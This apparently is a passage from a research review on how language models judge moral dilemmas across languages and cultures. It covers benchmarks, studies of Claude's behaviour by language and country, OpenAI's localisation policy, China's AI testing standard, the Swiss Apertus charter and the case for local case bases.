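Adaptation can also change facts that matter to the verdict. Amazon is best known as a retailer, while Naver runs a search engine and Kakao a messaging app. Replacing Amazon with Naver or Kakao would work in a case about the misuse of personal data, but not in one about warehouse workers. The more a case changes to fit local life, the less certain it is that people in the two countries are judging the same thing.

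Each situation in MCLASH comes with descriptions of characters, and the model has to judge the situation from a character's point of view. In one English case, a fire chief in Oregon thought he and his firefighters could keep the wood from trees they had cut down, and the state's ethics commission reprimanded him. The model has to say whether punishing him is acceptable to someone who values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. The correct answer is "ambiguous", because the character's values conflict. The Korean cases therefore test whether a model can apply stated values to a Korean situation. MCLASH doesn't record what people in Korea or India think of its cases, so the Korean cases don't test whether a model agrees with Koreans.

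Lee and colleagues also developed MET, a method for reasoning about such cases. The model picks the most relevant considerations from a list of 37, such as rights, duties or the interests of everyone affected, then uses them to reason in the user's language. In tests on three small models, this prompting alone changed the average MCLASH score by less than a point out of 100 for two and lowered it by 3.8 points for the third.

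Training helped more. The researchers generated 500 artificial dilemmas per language, each with five characters, and had each model reason about them. They then trained the model only on the reasoning that led to the correct answer. This version, called MET-D, raised MCLASH scores by an average of 3.7 points. The largest gain for one language was 12.9 points, in Malay.

Part of the average gain makes up for a loss that the researchers' own setup caused. The untrained Qwen3-4B model scored 2.2 points lower when forced to reason in the user's language. The trained model scored 4.0 points higher than that restricted version, but only about two points higher than the untrained model did when allowed to reason in any language.

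Lee and colleagues think the considerations that helped most in each language reflect its culture. Korean and Chinese scores gained from contractarianism, the theory that duties come from agreements. They connect this gain to the mutual obligations of Confucian thought. The link is weak, since contractarianism is a Western tradition and the correct answers depend on the characters' values rather than on Korean or Chinese opinion. Their other results suggest the models were mainly getting better at the languages. Training on Korean alone raised the Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi did the same for Korean. The two languages have similar word order but belong to very different cultures. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean slightly lowered the Chinese score.

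### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

In one Reddit post, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. Li and colleagues found that one model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. To find out whether such changes come from reading the case in Chinese or from reasoning in Chinese, they tested nine models on each combination of case language and reasoning language.

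They used 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and the 1,048 cases they had rewritten from CMoralEval. Let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be the percentage of writers a model blames when it reads the cases in language *s* and reasons in language *r*, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of the reasoning language is then

½ ( |*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)| ),

and the effect of the case's language is

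½ ( |*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)| ).

On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the percentage blamed by an average of 7.2 points, while changing the language of the case shifted it by 3.5. The results for the Chinese cases were similar. The table also includes averages recalculated from the percentages Li and colleagues publish for each model, and these averages don't match their headline figures. The effect of the reasoning language is still larger, but it could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3 times the effect of the case language.

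| Measure | Effect of reasoning language | Effect of case's language |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in percentage blamed, Reddit posts | 7.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Shift in percentage blamed, Chinese cases | 6.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Shift for the six models that nearly always obeyed the language instruction | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Recalculated shift, Reddit posts | 11.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Recalculated shift, Chinese cases | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |
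| Individual verdicts changed, Reddit posts | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Individual verdicts changed, Chinese cases | 13.1% | 16.1% |

The last two rows, which are averages over the nine models, give a different picture. Changing the language of the case altered at least as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. But those changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, whereas reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient. In a more detailed analysis of the Reddit posts, switching the reasoning language changed 19.3% of verdicts, and 67.9% of these changes were from blaming the writer to excusing them. The net shift is therefore

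19.3 × (0.679 − 0.321) ≈ 6.9 points,

close to the published average. For someone asking about their own family, the chance that their verdict changes matters more than the net shift, and it is roughly one in five whichever language the developer changes.

Some of these changes may come mostly from the rewording that translation involves rather than from the new language. In the experiment by van Nuenen and Sachdeva described earlier, retelling English dilemmas from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. A fair comparison would therefore include an English paraphrase of each case.

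The effect of the reasoning language is also hard to separate from the effect of the instruction used to set that language. Li and colleagues gave the models instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which specifies an identity as well as a language. When Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, read the Chinese cases in Chinese, it never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet the instruction raised the share of writers Ernie blamed from 31.5% to 43.6%. Some other part of the instruction must have affected its verdicts, perhaps the claim that it was a native English speaker.

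The Chinese versions of the Reddit posts also changed some details, because Li and colleagues asked a model for colloquial Chinese with cultural adaptation where appropriate. One writer who had been watching YouTube clips about a barbecue smoker became a user of Little Red Book, a Chinese social network. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Google Translate, changing the reasoning language had an effect of 7.8 points and changing the case's language had an effect of 3.4. The changed details therefore probably didn't cause the main pattern.

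### Different values, or just more lenient?

Some explanations suggest that the models switched to another culture's norms. In one Reddit post, a couple who had lost their home to their child's medical debts moved in with relatives and took a shower together. The hostess asked them to stop. One model blamed her when given the post in English but excused her when given it in Chinese, partly because "shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture", although nothing in the post suggests that the family is Chinese. A person in Vancouver who asks in Chinese about a Canadian in-law might not want a verdict based on Chinese customs.

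This example isn't typical. Li and colleagues picked it because the verdict and the reasons for it changed so much. They also estimated how strongly six moral concerns, including harm, loyalty and respect for authority, affected each model's verdicts. The order of importance was almost the same in both languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but most of the models gave more lenient verdicts in Chinese. One possible reason is that they reasoned less before answering, since their Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as the English. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, so the real difference is smaller.

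Telling a model to keep the same standards across languages may help a little. In a test with 30 stories, Li and colleagues asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply the principles they would use in English. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. With so few stories, Claude's improvement is probably a difference of one verdict.

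### Why did models score so badly in Hindi?

In the comparison with UniMoral's judges described earlier, the 13 open models that Farid and colleagues tested averaged 0.75 in English but 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers argue that the models rely on ideas shared across languages rather than on the norms of each community. The gap alone does not show that the models have learned the morals of English speakers and that Hindi speakers disagree with them.

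But the Hindi score is below the roughly 0.5 that random guessing would achieve if the two answers were correct equally often. A clash of values could explain that only if Hindi speakers rejected American verdicts more often than they accepted them, and nothing in the surveys discussed earlier suggests that they do.

The average also hides a sharp split between models:

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
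|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The two Llama models matched Hindi speakers about as well as they matched English speakers, while the other 11 models scored between 0.13 and 0.35 in Hindi. A clash of values is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma is American like the Llama models, yet it did far worse than chance. A clash of values would also make it hard to explain why the smaller Llama matched Arabic and Hindi speakers but not Spanish speakers.

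Unusable replies are a more likely cause. The models had to give their decision as a number in a strict computer-readable format, and a program extracted that number. Farid and colleagues describe a case in which someone has stopped exercising because their trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked whether this is a reasonable excuse, a model answered yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish and no in Arabic, while its Hindi reply contained no readable decision. The reason given in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, which looks more like a misreading of the case than a different moral view. At least one of the Arabic prompts also allowed the answer "uncertain", which can't match a yes-or-no verdict.

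The paper doesn't report how many replies in each language were unreadable, or how the researchers scored them. If they counted as wrong, the effect on the score is easy to estimate. Suppose that the two answers are correct equally often, that a share *s* of replies is readable, and that a share *a* of those is correct for each answer. Then

score = 2*as* / (1 + *s*).

The 11 weaker models averaged 0.24 in Hindi. They would get that score if about 32% of their replies were readable and those answers were no better than guesses (*a* = 0.5), or if 19% were readable and those answers were as good as their English ones (*a* = 0.75). A model could also score 0.13 by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer was correct in only 29% of cases. Neither explanation involves Hindi speakers' values. Farid and colleagues could settle whether these explanations are right by publishing the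 number of unreadable replies and the share of each answer for every model and language.

The scores in Russian (0.57) and Spanish need a different explanation. The models' answers in English, Russian and Spanish differed from one another in only 9% to 13% of the UniMoral cases. Unless that comparison left out many unreadable replies, the Russian score must be lower partly because the Russian-speaking judges gave different verdicts. This could reflect a real difference in values. It could also be chance, since the score is based on only 194 cases and UniMoral's panels of three judges can easily miss the majority view.

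Farid and colleagues also looked for a link between the models' choices and the moral values of the people who judged each case. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi they found no significant link with any value, although a sample of 194 cases could easily miss a weak one. In the wider study, Qwen3.5 explained its answers mostly in utilitarian terms, focusing on consequences, in every language except Hindi, where duty was more prominent. Farid and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with South Asian norms. But the model's verdicts were still not close to those of Hindi speakers, scoring only 0.34 against them.

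### An older study that found no inequality

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It translated accidents like those in the Moral Machine into more than 100 languages, in a collection called MultiTP, and found no significant inequality between languages. The models it tested are now outdated, but the results differ mainly because the study measured something else.

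Jin and colleagues used "inequality" to mean that models would be further from human preferences in languages with fewer speakers. Poor results in Hindi and Arabic wouldn't count as inequality in this sense, because both are among the world's most widely spoken languages. Li and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models' answers shift between languages. Both descriptions can be right, because answers can vary a great deal without being worse in languages with fewer speakers.

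MultiTP also compares a model's overall preferences, such as how often it spares the young, with those of Moral Machine players. A model could match the players' overall rate and still choose differently from them in many individual accidents. Farid and colleagues' scores count every such mismatch. Players in all 130 countries also leaned the same way on age, status and the number of lives, so a model with one fixed set of preferences would fit most languages about equally well. That wouldn't be true for cases that divide countries.

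### Does the language bring a model closer to its speakers?

The most direct test would be to give a model the same cases in two languages and compare both sets of verdicts with those of local people. Li and colleagues' Chinese cases come closest to this. The original annotations imply that the writer is to blame in 50% of them. The models blamed the writer less often than that in both languages, and 12 of the 13 models were further from 50% when they read and reasoned in Chinese than when they did both in English. This is evidence against the idea that using Chinese brings a model's verdicts closer to those of Chinese people, but it is weak, because the 50% comes from converting multiple-choice answers rather than from a survey of Chinese readers.

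Surveys provide a better record of what people think, but their questions are much simpler. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, drew on two international surveys for 13 questions about whether actions such as cheating on taxes, divorce and suicide can be justified. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, each question ten times in the languages of the original surveys. Its answers varied by language but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

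The effect of changing the language depended on the subject. The model's answers condemned tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere, more strictly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, they stayed close to Western opinion in every language. The paper says at one point that this made the model more restrictive than people outside the West, but its data imply the opposite, since Western countries are more accepting on these issues. On political violence, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did.

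Language is also too coarse to capture many national differences. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, all the interviews in 12 Latin American countries and territories were in Spanish. The model therefore gives essentially the same answers for all 12, however much opinion differs between them. The researchers also didn't test whether asking in English would have matched each country better or worse, so although their results show that using the local language isn't enough, it may still make a difference.

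Poor translation can't explain all of the variation. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave more than 30 models survey questions about values, which people had translated into eight European languages. They wanted to know whether a model resembles a polyglot, who has the same views in every language, or a crowd of people who each speak only one. Larger models trained to follow instructions were more consistent overall, but all the consistent ones still gave language-specific answers to certain questions. A developer who finds no difference between French and German on a few questions can't assume that the next question will show none.

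More open-ended tasks make the models' lack of variety easier to see. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared story morals written by people from 14 combinations of language and culture with morals from models including GPT-4o and Gemini. The models' morals were similar in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' versions. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. People who read them in only one language could easily find them sensible without noticing that readers elsewhere were getting much the same ones.

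## How do today's AI assistants treat users from different countries?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each guide their models with one set of written principles for the whole world. When a researcher told an older Claude model which country a user was writing from, its advice usually took the same position as it did without that information. Claude's tone varies with the language of the conversation, and Anthropic doesn't know how much of that variation is desirable. China has its own standard for AI services and a Swiss model has its own charter, but neither offers much guidance on everyday dilemmas like the one about the mother and the spare room.

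### Written principles, examples and ratings

Developers shape their assistants mainly through written principles, training examples and human ratings of answers. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* opens with an overview of goals and trade-offs, then gives the model direct instructions, including how to rank conflicting ones. OpenAI describes it in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

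Anthropic decides how it wants Claude to behave and trains it to answer accordingly, though it can't be certain that Claude will keep to the preferred values. The company calls its written principles a constitution. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues describe two stages of training on a constitution in *Living constitutions* (2026). The model first learns from answers that an AI has revised to fit excerpts from the document. It then writes new answers and gets feedback based on the constitution instead of on people's ratings.

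Neither company describes its assistant as looking up past verdicts, which gives no reason to assume that ChatGPT or Claude uses a case repository. The two assistants' behaviour is still relevant because a shared repository would also apply one standard to users everywhere.

### Advice for users in 12 countries

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, about subjects such as homosexuality, religion, military rule and the role of women. The model first answered each survey question five times. Pourdavood then turned each question into a request for advice. For example, a question about how justifiable homosexuality is became a request from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay and whose relatives disagreed about how to respond.

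Claude received each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, which the user named in an opening sentence as the place they were writing from. A separate copy of Claude then placed each of the 715 replies on the original survey scale.

On the survey questions, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with average opinion in Germany (0.861) and the Netherlands (0.846), and least strongly with that in Pakistan (0.289) and Libya (0.284). The United States came 14th, at 0.769. The margins of error for Germany and the United States overlap, so the order near the top isn't reliable, but the gap between Germany and Pakistan is much too large to be due to chance.

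Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of all 90 countries. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because it compares a single respondent with national averages. For example, people can only answer 1 or 2 when asked whether they would object to drug addicts as neighbours, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer falls outside the range. The ranking of countries is more dependable, since it hardly changed when Pourdavood used the full spread of answers in each country instead of the averages.

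Naming a country seldom changed the position that Claude's advice implied. Across the 11 countries with survey data, it changed in 138 of 545 comparisons, or 25%. Of those changes, 83 went towards the country's average opinion and 55 went away from it, a net movement in only

(83 − 55) / 545 ≈ 5%

of comparisons. Claude answered each version of a request only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between replies.

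Pourdavood reports that Claude made modest adjustments in tone for different countries, but its style of advice was much the same everywhere. Claude presented several views and leaned towards one in 61.4% of replies, made a clear recommendation in 29.8%, and left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5%. Its style varied more by subject than by country. It made a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family, but in only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

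Pourdavood chose these questions because countries disagree about them. The answers show where Claude stands on divisive subjects, but they probably exaggerate how often a user in Lagos or Dhaka would find its ordinary advice foreign. Pourdavood also used Claude to code the advice, which could hide shifts that a reader in Bangladesh would notice. A human coder agreed closely with Claude on a sample of 40 replies, but Pourdavood acknowledges that both had a Western perspective.

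One sentence about location is also a weak hint. However, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, discussed at the start, found that naming the country had a large effect on Claude. The results may differ because the studies measured different things, since a model can emphasize the family more without changing its answer to a survey question. Pourdavood also cites an experiment in which Tao and colleagues told GPT models to answer as a person from a given country. This brought the models closer to local opinion for 71% to 81% of countries. But these models were playing a part, whereas a user who mentions living in Egypt may be writing because they disagree with most Egyptians.

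The experiment can't show how much of Claude's outlook comes from its constitution and how much from its training text, most of which is in English. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same survey answers as Sonnet 4, but both models date from 2025, before Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026.

### Real conversations in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as helping with a conflict with a friend. The sample contains roughly 5,000 conversations in each of 20 languages for each of three newer Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

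For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in its replies. The researchers then used a statistical technique to derive four axes from the values that tended to appear together. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that the results would not simply reflect Hindi speakers asking for different things from Russian speakers.

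| Axis | Languages at one end | Languages at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic (most deference) | English (most caution) |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic (most warmth) | English and Russian (most rigour) |
| Depth or brevity | English (depth) | Arabic (brevity) |
| Candour or execution | Dutch (candour about its own errors) | Indonesian (a focus on results) |

Claude's warmth and rigour varied more between languages than its deference or depth did. In Hindi and Arabic, it was more polite and playful and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often questioned assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

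These are differences between averages, and the four axes together capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three models, was 0.17 standard deviations warmer than the overall average. If conversations follow a bell curve, about 57% of its conversations were warmer than the overall average, compared with 50% for a model exactly at the average.

Some of the differences between languages may come from how they were measured. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and it might mistake ordinary Hindi politeness for unusual warmth. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out some remaining bias.

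Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation. Claude's training data may include much more text in some languages than in others, or different kinds of text, such as more professional writing. Anthropic also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. Languages have different conventions for polite conversation, and a reply that seems helpfully direct in Russian might seem rude in Hindi. But if Claude is less willing to point out a plan's flaws when replying in Hindi, its Hindi-speaking users get worse service. The constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary by language, and Anthropic writes that deciding this would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

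### The same position in a different tone

Pourdavood found that Claude hardly adapts to a user's country, while Anthropic found that it varies with the user's language. Both can be right, because Pourdavood measured which side Claude took and Anthropic measured how it expressed itself. In the case of the mother and the spare room, Claude might tell a Hindi speaker that refusing is acceptable and offer a lot of sympathy. It might give a Russian speaker the same answer but ask pointed questions about the mother's health. Pourdavood's coder would give both replies the same number, but under Anthropic's labels they would fall at opposite ends of an axis.

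The studies also made different comparisons. Pourdavood kept the requests in English and changed the stated country, whereas Anthropic compared languages without looking at where people lived, so people writing in English from Mumbai and Texas were in the same group. The studies also used different models and covered different topics. Pourdavood's requests included questions about military rule, which most people don't ask about when they want help with a subjective task.

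Even together, the studies don't establish that Claude's positions stay the same in every language. In the experiments described earlier, many models changed their verdicts when the language changed. A difference in tone can also affect the substance. If Claude is more accommodating in Arabic, it might reassure an Arabic speaker whether she wants to take her mother in or refuse, where in English it would have warned her about the drawbacks of either choice. Anthropic hasn't measured what users decided afterward.

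### OpenAI's rules for local versions

In February 2026, OpenAI set out its policy on local versions of ChatGPT in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. It was testing a version for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum and teaching methods, and exploring pilots with other countries.

Under the policy, a local version may use a different language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts". If a country's law forces ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, and it also has to identify anything added. These commitments cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A shorter list of "red-line principles" applies to every use of its models and rules out, for example, helping with persecution or mass surveillance.

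The policy is clearer about facts than about moral questions. OpenAI writes that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values". On a moral question such as whether a daughter must take in her mother, a Korean version that treated her refusal as shameful and an American version that didn't might both comply. But OpenAI also says localisation can't override the binding rules in the Model Spec, and the policy doesn't explain how those rules would apply to such a case.

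In an earlier study, *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should behave. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where the best reply is debatable, ranked four possible replies to each request, and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

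Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may not be due to the Model Spec.

The 80% is also an average over a group that doesn't represent the world. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. If the rest were spread evenly over the other 18 countries, there were about 37 in each, which gives a margin of error of

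±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 37) ≈ ±16 percentage points

for a country where opinion is evenly split. That is too imprecise to tell whether Kenyans, say, agreed with the rules as much as Americans did.

The participants judged particular requests and replies, much as raters do for a case repository, but OpenAI used their judgments as evidence for changing its written rules. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements between cultures for later research. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values, but this project revised only one.

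### China's banks of test questions

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. Its main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix, which the standard marks as being for reference, explains how to test this with three banks of questions:

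- At least 2,000 questions test whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse to answer.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, customs, ethnic groups and history, as well as gender, age and health.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and at least 300 from each of the others. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the second bank and no more than 5% of those from the third, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The banks must cover every language the service supports, and their builders should update them at least once a month.

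The second and third banks resemble a small case repository, because each question comes with a verdict on what the AI should do. But the standard supplies only the categories and the minimum numbers. Whoever builds a bank has to write the questions, so two companies could follow the standard closely and test their models on quite different ones. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model before testing it again. If the second test uses the same questions, a high score might only mean that the model has learned those answers.

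The verdicts come from an official list of risks, not from a survey of Chinese users. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. The other groups cover discrimination, business offences, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None covers what children owe their parents. The standard requires AI services in China to follow local rules on politics and public order but leaves most everyday moral cases to the developers.

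### A Swiss charter and a Danish proposal

The Swiss AI Initiative trained its language model Apertus partly to follow a charter of local values. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the charter draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for several languages. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and the developers used these ratings to train Apertus. They used the charter in training only for controversial topics, but the instructions they recommend for running Apertus as a general chatbot also include a summary of it.

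Most of the charter's 11 articles don't seem particularly Swiss. They cover topics like response quality, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and excluded the roughly 12% who failed an attention check. Leaving out neutral answers, they report average agreement of 97.3%, but their published rates for the 11 articles average 96.4%.

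This is good evidence that few participants objected to the charter, but nobody asked people elsewhere the same questions. Kenyans might agree just as strongly that a chatbot should use verified facts. Participants ranked the article on collective decision-making, perhaps the closest to Swiss political tradition, among the less important ones.

People who agree on such general principles may also disagree about particular cases. Two people could both want a chatbot to respect "autonomy and personal boundaries", yet only one might want it to encourage the owner of the spare room to take the mother in. During training, Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, settled such questions by judging which answers best fitted a Swiss charter. The developers tested its ratings on answers that Qwen had made progressively worse. That test can show whether Qwen recognises a poor answer, but not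 whether it interprets the charter as Swiss people would.

Beltoft and colleagues propose a different kind of document for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. Each provision would be labeled settled, underdetermined, or contested. Settled provisions are broadly accepted, while underdetermined ones deliberately leave a question open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. Contested provisions include a main version, at least one minority version, and a record of who supported each and why. A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts.

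If older and younger Danes disagreed about what children owe their parents, for example, the constitution could record both views. The people who train or deploy the model would then decide whether it should present both views, follow the main version by default, or refer the question to a person.

Beltoft and colleagues haven't trained a model this way, but they simulated 1,000 citizens who propose and challenge provisions and a committee of 50 that decides on them. The process reliably kept harmful provisions to 10% or less of the document, even when 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. But the model's developers held half of the committee's seats, and the researchers assumed that all the developers were honest. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, nearly every provision in a typical run was harmful. The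 process therefore relied mostly on the developers' honesty, which a real country would have to find some way to check.

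## Would separate local case bases give better verdicts?

A local case base takes its verdicts, and perhaps its cases, from one country or community and applies them there. It should do better than a shared repository on cases that societies judge differently, provided enough local people have judged them. With only a handful of local judgments, a worldwide average can be a better guide to local opinion than those judgments. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether local case bases do better by applying one society's verdicts in another and counting the errors.

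### The case for local bases

The simplest argument for separate case bases is that local verdicts fit local expectations. If most people in Busan think a daughter with a spare room should take in her frail mother, a user there who follows advice based on American verdicts may be unprepared for her relatives' reaction.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, provide some support for this. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re³Culture, then tested how well various substitutes reproduced the values of each community's full sample. Another country's sample was a worse substitute than a small random selection of people from the right country. The test favored the random selections, because each was part of the sample it was supposed to reproduce. It also relied mainly on a questionnaire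 about general values, which may be a poor guide to verdicts. A participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who wants local verdicts therefore has to collect them directly instead of inferring them from a survey of local values.

Local people can also contribute situations that outsiders wouldn't think to record. The Re³Culture participants chose the questions they found most revealing about their own culture. Singaporeans picked religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the average for the four countries, and Chinese participants picked family 1.3 points more often. These gaps are small, though participants differed more clearly in the narrower subjects they chose within some topics. They were choosing from a pool that the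 researchers had assembled from chat logs and existing datasets and filtered with GPT-5.2, so they might have differed more if they had written their own questions.

The last argument for local case bases would hold even if a team in Seattle could accurately predict what local people would decide. People who have to live with a chatbot's influence on their families have some claim to a say in its verdicts.

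### Precedents against written rules

In the best-known experiment on group-specific precedents, Chen and Zhang tested their retrieval procedure on five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. The other two were crowd workers who had seen toxic posts online, divided by whether they had also been the target of one. Their task was to rate posts for toxicity from 1 to 5.

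In each group, some participants used written guidelines and others used the group's past decisions as precedents. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did the same tasks. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the group's average rating rounded to a whole number. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

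| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These large gains come from small samples. Only 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers took part, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments. If three people judged that batch with each method, as Chen and Zhang planned, the gain of 23.3 points amounts to seven decisions out of 30.

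The gains for people also depended on making the precedents binding, so that the cases participants marked as relevant determined the decision. When participants read the same cases but made the final decision themselves, four of the groups did no better than with guidelines. On r/AmItheAsshole it was the other way round, with a gain of 20 points when people decided for themselves. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum's moderators are unusually tolerant of doubtful comments, which may leave less for precedents to clarify. (The task there was to moderate comments, not to decide who was in the wrong.)

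Chen and Zhang gave each group only its own precedents. r/Games never received r/Coronavirus's decisions, for example, or a mixture of the two, so the experiment supports using precedents instead of rules but didn't test whether local precedents work better than shared ones. Even the support for precedents over rules is weaker for the toxicity groups, because both had the same general guidelines while the precedents carried each group's own ratings. The gain could have come from using cases or from using local information. None of the five groups is a national culture, either. Repeating the language model's part of the experiment with swapped precedents would be inexpensive and would provide more evidence about local case bases than the original did.

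### Borrowing precedents from elsewhere

Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, came closer to a swap. They trained 100 programs, each to predict what the moderators of one Reddit community would remove, and ran every program on comments removed from all the communities. Eight kinds of comment stood out among those that at least 85 programs would have removed, including racist or homophobic abuse, personal attacks and links to pornography.

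This suggests that a shared base could handle a good deal of moderation, at least on English-language forums. But the programs only predicted what moderators would do, and some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. One of the eight kinds is political comments about Donald Trump that go against a forum's own views, which can mean praise in one forum and criticism in another. Two forums could follow that rule and reach opposite verdicts on the same comment. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) describes narrower norms, with a middle layer shared by some communities, such as rules about replying with memes, and a bottom layer specific to one.

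The closest test at the country level measured how well language models know local customs. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, gave models 12 examples from one Arab country and tested them on questions about 13 Arab countries. Adding examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5's score on multiple-choice questions from 52% to an average of 69%. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge carries over from one country to another.

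In the paper's own comparison, examples from the United States also raised Qwen's score to 69%, and examples from two parts of Indonesia raised it to between 69% and 71%. American examples are unlikely to teach a model about Sudanese weddings, so Qwen probably learned how to answer that type of question. On a second test, which measured how likely the model found the correct ending of a statement, Arab examples raised the score by only about three points and American ones by two. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, fell from 70% to 55% on the multiple-choice questions when its prompt included Arab examples.

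Something similar may explain a result from law. *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) found that training a model on both Swiss and Indian court decisions improved its predictions. The researchers couldn't explain why, and warned that equating the two legal systems would be deeply problematic. Foreign cases might help a model recognise what matters in a dispute, even if their verdicts aren't the right ones to copy.

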